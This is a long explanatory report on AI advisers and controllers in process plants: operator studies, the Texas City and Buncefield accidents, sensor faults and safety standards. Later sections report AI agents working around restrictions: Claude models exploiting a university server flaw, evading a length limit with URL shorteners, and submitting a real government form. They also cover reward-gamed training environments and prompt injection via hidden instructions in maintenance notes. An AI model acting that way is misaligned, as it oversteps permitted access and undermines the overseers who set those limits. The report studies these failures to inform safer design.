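The advice could appear before the first alarm, which helps explain the early start. It also reduced the number of alarms in both simpler scenarios, but it did not reduce failures in either (p = 1).

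In the flood, AI advice made no significant difference to failures (p = 0.18). If Mietkiewicz and colleagues used the definition from *Managing the unexpected*, the last row of the table shows that people with the advice kept the reactor under control for 108 seconds less on average. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that advice helps most when the operator is overloaded.

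*Managing the unexpected* also estimates each group's chance of success, using a Bayesian network (a model of how the variables depend on one another) and a logistic regression. The figures below are those estimates, and the researchers did not publish the raw counts.

| Aids | Nitrogen failure, network | Nitrogen failure, regression | Alarm flood, network | Alarm flood, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
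| Unranked alarms, paper procedures | 69% | 79% | 22% | 31% |
| Ranked alarms, paper procedures | 87% | 84% | 52% | 38% |
| Ranked alarms, on-screen procedures | 86% | 87% | 36% | 43% |
| The same with AI advice | 91% | 89% | 31% | 45% |

The models give different results on whether AI advice helps in a flood. The regression codes the groups as a single number with one coefficient, so its estimated effect of the aids can only rise or fall steadily from the baseline to the AI group. It could not easily have shown that paper procedures worked better than on-screen ones. The network is more flexible, but its drop from 36% to 31% is about one person in a group of 21.

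Success in the flood was far from certain with any of the aids. Professional operators might have done much better, but they might also have gained less from the advice. The comparison suggests ranking alarms before adding AI advice, because a company can rank its alarms without AI and ranking had the clearer benefit in the flood.

### Less effort, less understanding?

Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that AI advice lowers operators' workload but weakens their situation awareness. They state both effects more firmly than their results support.

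They measured workload in 48 people with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six scales. The overall score did not differ significantly between people with and without the advice (p = 0.59). Only frustration was significantly lower. With six independent scales, there is about a 26% chance that at least one will cross the 5% threshold by luck:

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

Physical measurements give some further support. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) analysed 41 people from the same experiments. Those with AI advice had pupils 5% to 9% smaller during critical alarms (p = 0.003), which can be a sign of less mental effort. Pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly. But pupils also respond to light, and the two groups were looking at different parts of the screen.

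People with AI advice scored significantly lower on questions that tested their awareness during the scenarios. When they rated their own awareness afterwards, their ratings did not differ significantly from those of people without advice on any of the ten scales. People may not notice that they understand less, so the questions could be the better test.

But the AI group answered those questions right after specific actions, while the other groups answered at set times, especially at 6, 8 and 12 minutes (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Experiment data*). Someone who has just been busy may give a worse answer than someone who has been watching quietly. The timing could therefore account for some of the gap, but nobody can tell how much.

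The abstract of *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI advice increased operators' awareness, but the paper's results show lower scores on both measures of awareness. The paper also found that, averaged across the three scenarios, the plant recovered about equally well with and without AI.

The eye-tracking data shows one way awareness could fall. People with AI advice looked more at the suggestion box and less at the procedures. Some followed only the AI, while others ignored it or checked it against the procedures. Yet within the AI group, people who accepted more of the suggestions tended to score higher on awareness, which suggests that blind reliance isn't the whole explanation.

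These papers all use overlapping groups of participants, so they don't independently confirm each other's findings. Two of the researchers also worked for Hugin Expert, the company whose software the team used to build the adviser.

The formaldehyde experiments provide little evidence about over-reliance in the strict sense, which means following a machine's wrong advice or missing what it fails to report, because the researchers designed the advice to be correct. Linda Skitka and colleagues tested for over-reliance on a flawed aid in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer aid that was usually reliable but failed to report a few events. They caught 59% of those events, while people with no aid caught 97%. Both groups had instruments that showed the events.

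That result matters for any system that waits for an operator's approval. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases. The operator catches half of these errors, but also replaces 3% of the AI's correct proposals with a wrong action. The share of wrong actions is then

0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.03 ≈ 0.054

This is slightly worse than accepting every proposal. The operator could still make the plant safer if the errors they catch are the dangerous ones, so a trial of an approval step should record both the number of errors and their consequences.

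### Advice that operators don't use

Operators can also trust a machine too little. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tested an early neural-network adviser for electricity grids that suggests what to do if losing a line or transformer would overload other equipment or push voltages outside their limits. Only one person took part, so this case study cannot show how grid operators behave in general.

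The participant worked through seven scenarios with and without the adviser and was slower with it in four, though the difference in speed was not statistically significant. In five scenarios, the participant trusted the adviser less than the written procedures on every measure, rating the adviser about 2 out of 5 on average and the procedures 3 or slightly more.

The participant often ignored the adviser's suggestions because interpreting them took longer than solving the problem. The adviser identified equipment by number, while grid operators know it by name, so each suggestion needed translating. It also too often recommended cutting off customers, which operators treat as a last resort. The participant solved every scenario without cutting anyone off.

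One scenario shows how difficult it is to judge an AI adviser. A participant dealt with the loss of a transformer first without the adviser and later with it. With the adviser, the participant needed less drastic changes to the grid, and the penalty score fell from 369 to 182. But the solution took 918 seconds instead of 468, partly because the participant made more checks. Trust in the adviser stayed low. Memory of the first attempt may explain some of the improvement.

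Advice seems to work better when it saves operators a search. Abbas and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 32 graduate students had to identify the right procedure for abnormal events in a simulated nuclear plant. A support system cut both their errors and their decision time by 25%. Mietkiewicz and colleagues point out that the experiment did not measure situation awareness.

Some control rooms already use AI advisers. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first such tools used in an electricity transmission control room. GridOptions offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines and leaves the decision to them. The paper does not measure whether operators make better decisions with it.

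There is even less evidence on assistants that answer operators' questions in ordinary language. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) proposes a trial at the CERN physics laboratory. The trial would measure the accuracy of the answers, the operators' workload and trust, and how often they intervene per shift. Operators would mark each suggestion as correct, partly correct or incorrect. These measures are sensible, but there are no results yet. Fewer interventions would not necessarily be a success, since they could also mean that operators had stopped checking.

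### Keeping operators in practice

Simulators let operators rehearse faults that are too rare or too dangerous to practise on a real plant. But Bainbridge noted that nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she favoured teaching general problem-solving methods over rehearsing fixed responses. The alarm-flood tests at Secunda give this approach some support, although many operators there soon dropped the general method they had learned. One training session is therefore unlikely to be enough, and a company would have to retest its operators after some months to find out how often they need practice.

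Running the plant by hand gives operators a different kind of practice. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. At Yokkaichi, an operator would make about four valve adjustments in an hour without the AI, and the plant would use some extra steam. This would keep the operator familiar with how the column responds on an ordinary day. Operators would still need a simulator to train for upsets, since a company can hardly switch off a working controller during a real one just for practice.

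Explanations might help operators check the AI's advice instead of following it blindly. In the formaldehyde experiments, people who found the AI easier to understand also had better situation awareness. This is only a correlation, and people who understood the plant well may have found the advice easier to follow. Mietkiewicz and colleagues propose a "what if" display that would show the likely result of each suggestion, but have not tested it. Wenskovitch and colleagues warn that explanations may not be enough to build trust. Their participant needed better recommendations, with equipment names instead of numbers.

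Mietkiewicz and colleagues also recommend reserving AI advice for situations in which operators do not have time to follow the ordinary procedures. Otherwise, operators would work through the procedures themselves and learn more about the plant. The aim is reasonable, but the recommendation fits poorly with the team's own results. The advice helped most with the two simpler faults and had no clear benefit in the alarm flood, when operators were under the most pressure.

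### When nobody is on site

Remote operation makes all of this harder. The Norwegian oil company Aker BP is building three platforms for its Yggdrasil oil and gas development, more than 150 kilometres offshore, and plans to start production in 2027. According to Koch's article in POWER, operators will run them from a control room in Stavanger. Two of them, Hugin B and Munin, will normally be unstaffed, and Aker BP hopes to leave the third, Hugin A, unstaffed for periods as well.

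The company plans to use AI to detect unusual readings, predict failures and schedule work, and eventually wants to start the field with a single button. Koch expects the AI to make recommendations to planners and operators at first, so the people in Stavanger should still be making many decisions in the early years. If the automation succeeds, they will make fewer decisions and be less practised when something goes wrong.

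They also cannot send a colleague to look at a valve. In the formaldehyde simulation, the participant had to hold the reactor's temperature for 18 minutes while a field operator repaired the cooling. A helicopter flying at 250 km/h needs 36 minutes to cover 150 kilometres:

150 / 250 × 60 = 36 minutes

That excludes the time to assemble a crew, and bad weather may prevent the flight. A fault that needs a repair on the platform within 18 minutes would therefore have to end in a shutdown, however skilled the operator in Stavanger was.

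Koch's article does not explain what happens if the AI cannot handle a situation. In principle, the system could hand control to the operator in Stavanger, hold the platform in a stable state such as reduced production, or shut it down. A handover works only if the operator has time to understand the problem and the communications link is working. Holding the platform in a stable state gives the operator more time, but only if that state stays safe without repairs.

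An unstaffed platform needs to shut down by default when nobody responds in time, because shutting down does not depend on anyone's attention or skill. For example, if operators need up to 15 minutes to understand the problem and the pressure will reach its limit in 10, the system should begin a controlled shutdown without waiting for them. But a shutdown stops production, so the company has a financial reason to let the AI keep trying to fix the problem, which leaves operators less time to take over.

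## How delegated monitoring and control fail

Operators, PID loops and AI systems all depend on measurements that may be wrong. Two accidents in 2005, at an American refinery and a British fuel depot, followed false level readings. Investigators described both in enough detail to show what data an AI monitor would have had, although neither accident involved machine learning.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a 52-metre distillation tower during a start-up. Flammable liquid escaped through the relief system and exploded, killing 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the level reading had been falling for three hours while the tower filled.

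| Time | Level reading | True level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% | 48 m |

The instrument covered only about 1.5 metres near the bottom of the tower. It measured how strongly the liquid buoyed up a submerged body, so once the liquid covered that body, the reading depended only on density. A liquid with 0.705 times the density of water would have given 100%. The furnace heated the liquid at the bottom to about 150 °C, which lowered its relative density to about 0.55 and gave a reading of

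0.55 / 0.705 × 100 ≈ 78%

Nobody had updated the instrument's calibration sheet since 1975, when the tower belonged to a different process with a different feed.

The operator had reasons to believe the reading. The level normally dropped as the tower warmed up, and a second high-level alarm did not sound because it was broken. The sight glass, which would have shown the liquid directly, had for years been too dirty to read.

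The flow meters gave a better clue. About 20,000 barrels a day were entering the tower. The outflow meter showed 4,100, although almost nothing was leaving. Even with that false figure, the tower was gaining

(20,000 − 4,100) × 0.159 / 24 ≈ 105 m³ an hour

That adds up to almost 300 m³ in the nearly three hours before any liquid left the bottom of the tower, so the level could not have been falling. An AI monitor that compared the flows with the level could have caught the error. A simple calculation on the operator's display could have caught it too, but the control system showed the two flows on separate screens and did not calculate the balance.

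A monitor trained only on the tower's past start-ups might have missed the overfilling. Operators routinely filled the tower above the level instrument's range, and most of the 19 start-ups in the previous five years had departed from the written procedure. The training data would therefore have included many cases of overfilling labelled as normal.

Ordinary automatic control might have prevented the accident despite the false reading. The procedure called for a level loop with a setpoint of 50%. Because the reading stayed far above that, the loop would have opened the valve and drained the tower. The operator kept the valve closed, partly because of a misunderstood instruction about where to send the product. An AI system given the same instruction might have kept it closed too.

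### Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was delivering petrol to Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, England. The regulators' official account, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, says the level gauge stuck at 03:05. The tank's three alarms all used that gauge's reading, so none could sound. A separate switch should have stopped the flow, but it needed a padlock to hold a lever in the working position, and nobody had fitted one. By 05:37 petrol was overflowing. The vapour exploded just after 06:00 and injured more than 40 people.

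After the level gauge stuck, petrol kept flowing into the tank at 550 m³ per hour, according to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006). Ten minutes of that flow is about 92 m³, or 1.5% of the tank's capacity, so a simple comparison of the flow with the level reading would have exposed the fault more than an hour before the tank overflowed.

But the supervisors had no flow readings for that pipeline, so an AI monitor with only their data would have had none. A steady level reading did not prove the gauge was faulty, because a tank could be supplying road tankers while it filled. The best remaining clue was that the gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and a monitor with a record of those failures might have warned the supervisors to check it.

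The depot could have compared the tank's level with its filling data without AI. The Competent Authority says that later versions of the gauging software could sound an alarm when the two did not match. The Joint Research Centre reports that the installed version could already compare a tank's intended and actual movement, but that staff had not set this function up correctly for Tank 912.

### Process change or faulty instrument?

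Both accidents show why a monitor needs more than one kind of measurement. Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, proves that a single signal is sometimes not enough, however good the software. The reading y is the sum of the true value x, the instrument's error b and random noise n:

y = x + b + n

If y starts to rise by β every second, either x or b could be rising. The readings are the same in both cases, so no test on them can do better than guessing, unless the rise is too fast for the process to produce.

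A second measurement can settle the question if it shows how fast x is changing and does not share the first instrument's fault. For a tank, flow meters can provide this measurement. The monitor adds up the measured changes and subtracts the total from the first instrument's reading, y. If that instrument is drifting, the difference grows in proportion to time t, while the accumulated noise grows only with √t, so even a slow drift eventually exceeds the noise.

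Klymenko tested this with conventional statistical detectors on simulated signals. The method attributed only 2 of 207 detected drifts to the instrument when it had one signal, but attributed 198 of 213 correctly when it had a second. When Klymenko added artificial faults to recorded industrial signals, which had no second channel, detection fell from 96.3% to 80.8% and false alarms rose from 0.22 to 3.6 an hour.

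A wrong attribution is more dangerous when the software can act on it. Honeywell's system, for example, may replace a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value. If a reactor is getting hotter but the software mistakes the rise for sensor drift, the temperature loop will receive a normal value and leave the cooling valve where it is. The reactor will keep heating until another instrument or the safety instrumented system responds.

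### When the plant changes after training

The calibration at Texas City was decades out of date, and a trained model can also go out of date when plant data no longer resembles its training data. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) lists ageing equipment, variable materials, worn sensors and new operating conditions among the causes of this distribution shift. It warns that methods which wait for a model's errors to grow may detect the shift late.

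A controller can become unstable after maintenance. Suppose it has learned to make valve moves that each remove 90% of a temperature error. During a shutdown, the company installs a larger valve, and the same moves now have 2.5 times the effect. Each move then changes the error to

new error = (1 − 0.9 × 2.5) × old error = −1.25 × old error

If the temperature is 10 °C too high, it will be 12.5 °C too low after one move and almost 16 °C too high after two. The swings will grow until the valve reaches the end of its travel or the plant trips. A badly tuned PID loop can do the same, but an engineer can correct it by changing three constants. A learned controller may need a new simulator and retraining. A monitor should easily notice swings of this size, though perhaps only after the first few.

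Slower changes are harder to judge. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) notes that a change in operating conditions can produce model errors indistinguishable from those of a real fault, causing more false alarms. Engineers can let the model adapt to new data, but it may then learn to treat a real fault as normal.

In a steel rolling mill, sensor readings can change because a new product changes the force and speed of rolling or because a bearing is failing. Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, describe a system that detects the change, adapts its model and shows an expert which sensors now influence the result. The expert uses information such as recent repairs to decide whether the change is healthy. They demonstrated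 the method on simulated data from a four-stand mill, so it still needs a trial on a real mill.

A simple adaptive monitor shows how a fault can escape. Suppose that every day it moves its expected temperature a tenth of the way towards the latest reading, and sounds an alarm if a reading is more than 6 °C from the expected value. If a fault raises the temperature by 0.5 °C a day, the gap will settle at

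0.5 / 0.1 = 5 °C

The alarm will never sound, even after 60 days, by which time the temperature has risen 30 °C. An ordinary alarm with a fixed limit would catch this fault, which is a good reason to keep one alongside any model that adapts.

### Damage that the reward leaves out

A controller can also do exactly what its designers rewarded and still damage the plant. Suppose a reinforcement-learning controller earns points for production and runs a furnace hotter to get more of it. The extra output is worth $400 a day. But the heat makes coke build up faster in the tubes, so the company must clean them every 200 days instead of every 300. If each cleaning costs $300,000, the added cost is

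300,000 / 200 − 300,000 / 300 = $500 a day

The controller's score improves while the company loses $100 a day, and hotter tubes may also fail sooner.

Including the cost of cleaning in the reward may not be enough, because the factor γ shrinks distant costs as well as distant rewards. If γ is 0.99 and the controller makes a move every five minutes, a cost 30 days away is 8,640 steps ahead. Its weight is 0.99⁸⁶⁴⁰, or less than 10⁻³⁷, so it has practically no effect on the controller's choices. Designers can instead penalize the damage as it happens, for example by deducting points whenever the estimated rate of coking rises.

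A separate monitor with suitable measurements could detect this damage, even though the controller's own score would show no problem. Coke insulates the tubes, so the furnace needs more fuel or hotter metal to heat the same flow. The monitor could find this change by comparing fuel, flow and temperatures over weeks.

Faulty rewards have already caused trouble in language models. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, said it was removing or fixing training environments that had rewarded models for working around restrictions on their tools. This is evidence that training can reward behaviour its designers did not want, but it does not show how often this happens with plant controllers.

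### Controllers that work against each other

Two controllers that each work well alone can make a plant unstable together. Suppose the pressure in a shared steam main falls 1 bar below its target. Two AI controllers, each trained alone, both order enough extra steam to correct the whole error. The pressure ends up 1 bar too high, so both cut back, and it falls to 1 bar too low again. With three controllers, the error doubles at every step:

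−1, +2, −4, …

Each controller's records would show a sensible response to the pressure it measured. A monitor would have to see all the controllers' actions together to find the cause. Engineers can avoid the problem by making one controller responsible for the pressure and having the others request steam from it.

People can fail to coordinate in much the same way. At Buncefield, staff elsewhere controlled the pipeline that fed Tank 912. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 m³ an hour, enough to cut the time to fill the last 300 m³ of a tank from 33 minutes to 20. Nobody told the depot's supervisors about the change, and an AI controller at the depot would have needed the same information.

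### One fault at many sites

A company that develops a good model for one plant will want to use it at others. *TARD* (2025), a paper on adapting fault detectors to new conditions, warns that a model trained on one unit may miss faults and raise many false alarms on another. Even if the sites are similar enough for the model to work, it will make the same mistakes at all of them.

Suppose 20 plants each have a 1% chance a year of a serious control failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more plants fail in the same year is less than one in 700,000. If the failures instead all come from one fault in a shared model, the chance that all 20 fail in the same year is 1%. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, 0.2 a year, but the shared fault could shut down much of a country's fuel supply at once.

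Duplicate equipment has the same weakness. One Buncefield supervisor had asked for a second high-level switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable. If the same contractor had fitted another switch of the same design, that switch would probably also have lacked its padlock.

An update can introduce the same fault into several plants where the AI has worked well for years. Vyas and colleagues point out that the provider of a cloud-based language model may change it without notice. They advise companies to keep the same model version where they can, record the version with every decision, and test each update on recorded faults. A company could also update one plant first and wait before changing the rest. But when plants share a model, a fault found and reported at one can be corrected at all of them.

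### Tampering and intrusion

An attacker can create the same false readings as a broken instrument, and can choose ones that look plausible. Comparing several measurements helps only if the attacker does not control them all. Independent instruments, with their own wiring and no connection to the AI system, therefore help against both faults and attacks.

Language-model agents can also fail because they read text as well as measurements. Vyas and colleagues warn of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a maintenance note or a supplier's manual. The agent might treat a sentence in the note as an order and propose a harmful setpoint. A validator that checks proposed actions against the state of the plant could still reject that setpoint, but a false note could also lead the agent to propose an unnecessary action that the validator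 permits.

AI may also require new connections to the control network. A company can send plant data out through a one-way link for monitoring, but a remote system that controls the plant also needs an inbound connection. Access rights also matter. At Buncefield, anyone in the control room could change the gauge's alarm settings. The Competent Authority found no sign that this contributed to the accident, but an intruder with the same access could have disabled the alarms.

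Attacks are becoming faster. On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that hackers were using AI tools to carry out several stages of an intrusion with little human involvement, and that such campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure since at least October. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that the bureau told organisations to watch exposed online services, supplier portals and cloud systems. A supplier that maintains an AI controller remotely might connect through these same routes.

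An earlier FBI advisory described one such tool, ARTEX, with which an attacker can go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Hackers had used it since at least August against sectors including energy and manufacturing, according to Habertürk's *FBI'dan siber saldırı uyarısı*. Neither report describes an attacker using these tools to operate plant equipment, and access to a company's office network does not necessarily give access to that equipment.

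Older weaknesses still matter too. Combs (2026) reports in *FBI working with private sector and US allies* that recent hacks linked to Iran affected American water systems. At the conference Combs covered, an FBI official advised keeping certain devices offline, particularly those linked to critical infrastructure. A plant that follows this advice will find it harder to use a cloud-based AI system.

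### Agents that work around restrictions

An AI agent can take unwanted actions even when no one is attacking it. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on what Claude models had done on other organisations' websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that most cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude could not finish a task and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

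In one case, after a university's analysis tool returned an error, an AI model found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands and complete the calculation. Other models used web-address shorteners to get around a length limit that Anthropic had set partly to block attacks. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*).

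These models had web access and general-purpose tools, so they could find routes that nobody had planned. A plant agent that can take only a few kinds of action has far fewer options. Alhazmi's agent, for example, could not write a program, log in to another computer or send a new kind of command. After a rejection, it could only choose another action from its short list of permitted actions or do nothing.

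That is a strong protection, but the agent may still reach a forbidden result through permitted actions. If the validator refuses an increase in feed, the agent might raise production by changing a different setpoint. Several permitted changes can also together cause a trip, as happened three times in Alhazmi's simulations. The interface is narrow only if the agent has no other way to act. An agent that can edit the validator's settings or use an engineer's account can do much more than its official list of actions allows.

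In some of Anthropic's cases, models confused practice with reality. One model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. In an earlier analysis of more serious security incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. A plant agent that tries actions on a simulator could make a similar mistake if the simulator and the plant accept the same commands. Engineers can prevent this by giving the agent separate connections to the simulator and the plant, and having the validator control the plant connection.

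### What incident records leave out

Public records are too incomplete to establish how often machine learning caused or worsened industrial incidents in 2025 and 2026. Official investigators study serious accidents, while most false alerts, overrides and unnecessary trips are recorded only in company logs. Even a published report may include a wrong valve movement but not whether a person, a fixed rule or a trained model caused it. A count of incidents would also not give a failure rate without the number of hours that AI systems were in service.

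Research papers fill little of this gap, since few of those Henkel and colleagues reviewed contained evidence aimed at deployment. The announcements from Fadhili and Ruwais don't report overrides either.

Companies may not know about their own failures. At Buncefield, staff did not enter the gauge's 14 failures in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often it had stuck. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026. If an AI controller slightly damaged a furnace every day, the damage could go unnoticed for longer, because nobody outside the plant would have reason to complain.

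In October 2026 the US government began requiring AI companies to notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models, Ghaffary reports. It is unclear whether this would cover a plant upset that involved no security breach. To count such upsets, plants would need to record on their own incident forms whether an AI system was running, which version it was, what it did and whether anyone overrode it.

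### How people fail

AI should be judged against human operators, who also fail at these tasks, rather than against perfection. The operator at Texas City had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row, usually on five or six hours' sleep. BP had estimated that running the operator's three units took 10.5 hours of each shift even when they were steady, and on the day of the explosion one of them was starting up. At Buncefield, supervisors sometimes worked 84 hours in a week. On the night of the explosion there, they seem to have been confused about which pipeline was filling which tank, partly because their screen could fully show only one tank at a time.

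Software has real advantages for monitoring because it does not get tired and can check every tank at once. But the false calibration, the broken alarm and the missing padlock were maintenance failures, and an AI system would have had the same problems. Shorter hours, a second operator and working instruments would have helped without any AI.

People also work around restrictions. Most start-ups at Texas City broke the written procedure. Buncefield's supervisors often freed the stuck gauge by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and they did not always log the fault. This kept petrol moving but hid how unreliable the gauge was. An AI agent that did the same would be no worse than the supervisors, but if the company installed it at 20 depots, it could hide faults this way at all 20.

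## How safety is proved, limited and regulated

A company can let an AI controller run part of a plant without trusting it completely, because separate equipment shuts the plant down if the controller makes a serious mistake. The accident rate then depends on how often the shutdown equipment fails to respond, which engineers can estimate fairly well, and on how often the AI makes a shutdown necessary, which is much harder to establish.

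### Why the trip is separate

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, divides each system into safety functions, each typically with a sensor, a logic unit and a valve. A reactor's pressure trip, for example, would normally have its own sensor and a feed valve that the controller cannot open, so the trip still works if a controller fault raises the pressure. Keeping the trip separate from the controller also lets engineers change the controller without re-examining the trip's logic, and keeps the trip simple enough to analyse thoroughly.

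The standard grades each function by safety integrity level (SIL), according to the average probability that it fails when the plant needs it.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces the accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

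These figures apply to functions needed no more than once a year. For functions needed more often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead.

Engineers do not have to wait for accidents to estimate such small probabilities. They take failure rates from the records of many similar valves and sensors, and they test the installed equipment at fixed intervals. A fault that occurs between two tests stays hidden for half the interval on average, so the probability of failure on demand is roughly

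λT / 2

where λ is the rate of hidden dangerous faults and T is the time between tests. With one such fault per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), the result is 0.0044, which is within SIL 2. A newly trained neural network has no comparable record, and a yearly test would not show how it will respond to an upset it has never met.

The accident rate is the demand rate multiplied by the probability of failure on demand. Suppose a reactor's pressure reaches the trip limit once every five years, and the trip has a 0.005 probability of failing. The expected rate of unprotected overpressure is

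0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001 a year

or once in 1,000 years. If an AI controller drives the pressure to the limit three times as often, the rate rises to once in about 330 years, although nobody has touched the trip. An AI controller that catches upsets early could lower the rate instead. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies, gives a change in the demand rate as its example of how AI can affect safety indirectly.

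The multiplication is valid only if the cause of the demand does not also disable the trip. Suppose the controller and the trip share a pressure sensor, and a tenth of the demands arise because that sensor reads too low. The trip would miss all of those, so the accident rate would be

0.02 + 0.18 × 0.005 ≈ 0.021 a year

or once in 48 years. Alhazmi's tests of language-model agents could not reveal this problem, because the simulated trips responded to the plant's true state and not to its measurements.

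### What a trip cannot prevent

A trip acts only when a measured quantity reaches a limit. It cannot stop a corroded pipe from leaking at normal pressure, or a furnace from slowly wearing out at a temperature just below the limit. A trip can also be too slow, for example if the pressure can rise from the trip limit to a dangerous level in five seconds but the valve takes ten seconds to close.

Some hazards remain after a successful trip. The core at Three Mile Island melted after the reactor had shut down, because its radioactive material kept giving off heat. Hot material left in a chemical reactor can also be dangerous.

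Shutting down and restarting have risks of their own, because temperatures and flows change quickly, equipment heats and cools unevenly, and operators do more by hand than in normal running. The Texas City explosion happened during a start-up. Suppose, for illustration, that each shutdown and restart has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious accident. Ten shutdowns and restarts a year would then add 0.001 accidents a year, as much as the pressure hazard in the first example. An AI system that causes needless trips can therefore make a plant more dangerous even if the safety equipment works every time.

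Trying too hard to avoid a shutdown is also dangerous. Alhazmi's agents could choose an orderly shutdown, but none of 156 episodes ended that way, and the main score would have counted it as a failure. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that an agent would recognise when it should shut the plant down.

### Thirty-four years without a failure

To estimate how often an AI controller will fail dangerously, a company might run it and count the failures. Suppose there have been none in n hours, and that failures occur at random at a constant rate λ. The probability of such a clean record is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

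e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / n ≈ 3 / n

The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone cannot show that.

After a year without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about three failures a year. To show that the rate is below one failure per 100,000 hours, the company would need to run the controller for 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, without a failure. If the controller failed once, the required running time would rise to about 54 years.

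Under IEC 61511, the lowest dangerous failure rate that a company may assume for an ordinary control system, meaning one not built to that safety standard, is one failure in 100,000 hours. Showing by operation alone that an AI controller achieves even this rate would take longer than many control systems stay in service.

Thirty-four similar plants could collect the same hours in one year, but only if they ran the same version of the controller in comparable conditions. Retraining weakens the earlier evidence because the new version may behave differently. ISO/IEC warns that a model that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. Even the four years at Yokkaichi would lower the bound only to about 0.75 failures a year, assuming the controller ran throughout and did not change.

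The calculation also gives every hour equal weight. A controller that has run for 10,000 calm hours and 20 disturbed ones has a long record, but very little of it covers upsets.

### Thirty-nine successes in 39 trials

Alhazmi's main agent kept the simulated plant within its limits in all 39 episodes. By a similar calculation, this result is still compatible with a failure in about one upset in 14. If an agent fails with probability p in each independent trial, it succeeds in all 39 with probability (1 − p)³⁹. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on p of 7.4%, close to the 7.7% from the shortcut 3/39.

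But those episodes came from 13 scenarios, each run three times with different measurement noise. If the outcome depended only on the scenario, the second and third runs would add no information. Statisticians allow for this by reducing the number of trials:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. Because the agent never failed, ρ cannot be estimated from the data, so the table shows three possible values.

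| Correlation between repeated runs | Effective trials | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 39 | 7.4% |
| 0.5 | 19.5 | 14% |
| 1 (identical outcomes) | 13 | 21% |

Repeat runs of the same scenario are probably positively correlated, because Alhazmi accepted a scenario only if the plant behaved consistently in all three runs, both with the basic loops alone and with the full conventional controls. The repeats still add some information, since the language model can respond differently each time. Only five of the scenarios were dangerous without intervention. For those, the bound is 18% if all 15 runs were independent and 45% if each scenario counts once.

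The bounds also apply only to upsets like those tested. Alhazmi fixed the test scenarios before running any language model and developed the prompt on separate scenarios, which makes it less likely that the agent was tuned to pass. But the test included no upsets beyond the prepared protections, so the 39 successes provide no bound for those upsets.

### Evidence that does not take decades

Simulation can supply more trials. A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than the plant covers 34 years in less than two weeks. But the 3/n bound then applies to the simulated plant. It carries over to the real one only if the simulator includes the right faults in the right proportions. Alhazmi, for example, injected no artificial sensor or valve faults. CISA and its partners advise companies to test AI first on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic systems with real hardware, and only after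 that in the working plant.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property for every permitted input, including inputs that nobody has tested. Suppose a very small controller sets a cooling valve's opening, in per cent, from the temperature T:

u = 20 + 3 × max(0, T − 80)

If the temperature reading T is between 60 and 100 °C, the valve opening u is always between 20% and 80%. Verification software can apply similar reasoning to a neural network, although the calculation becomes much harder as the network grows. A proof of these limits doesn't show that opening the valve to 80% provides enough cooling, or that the temperature reading is correct.

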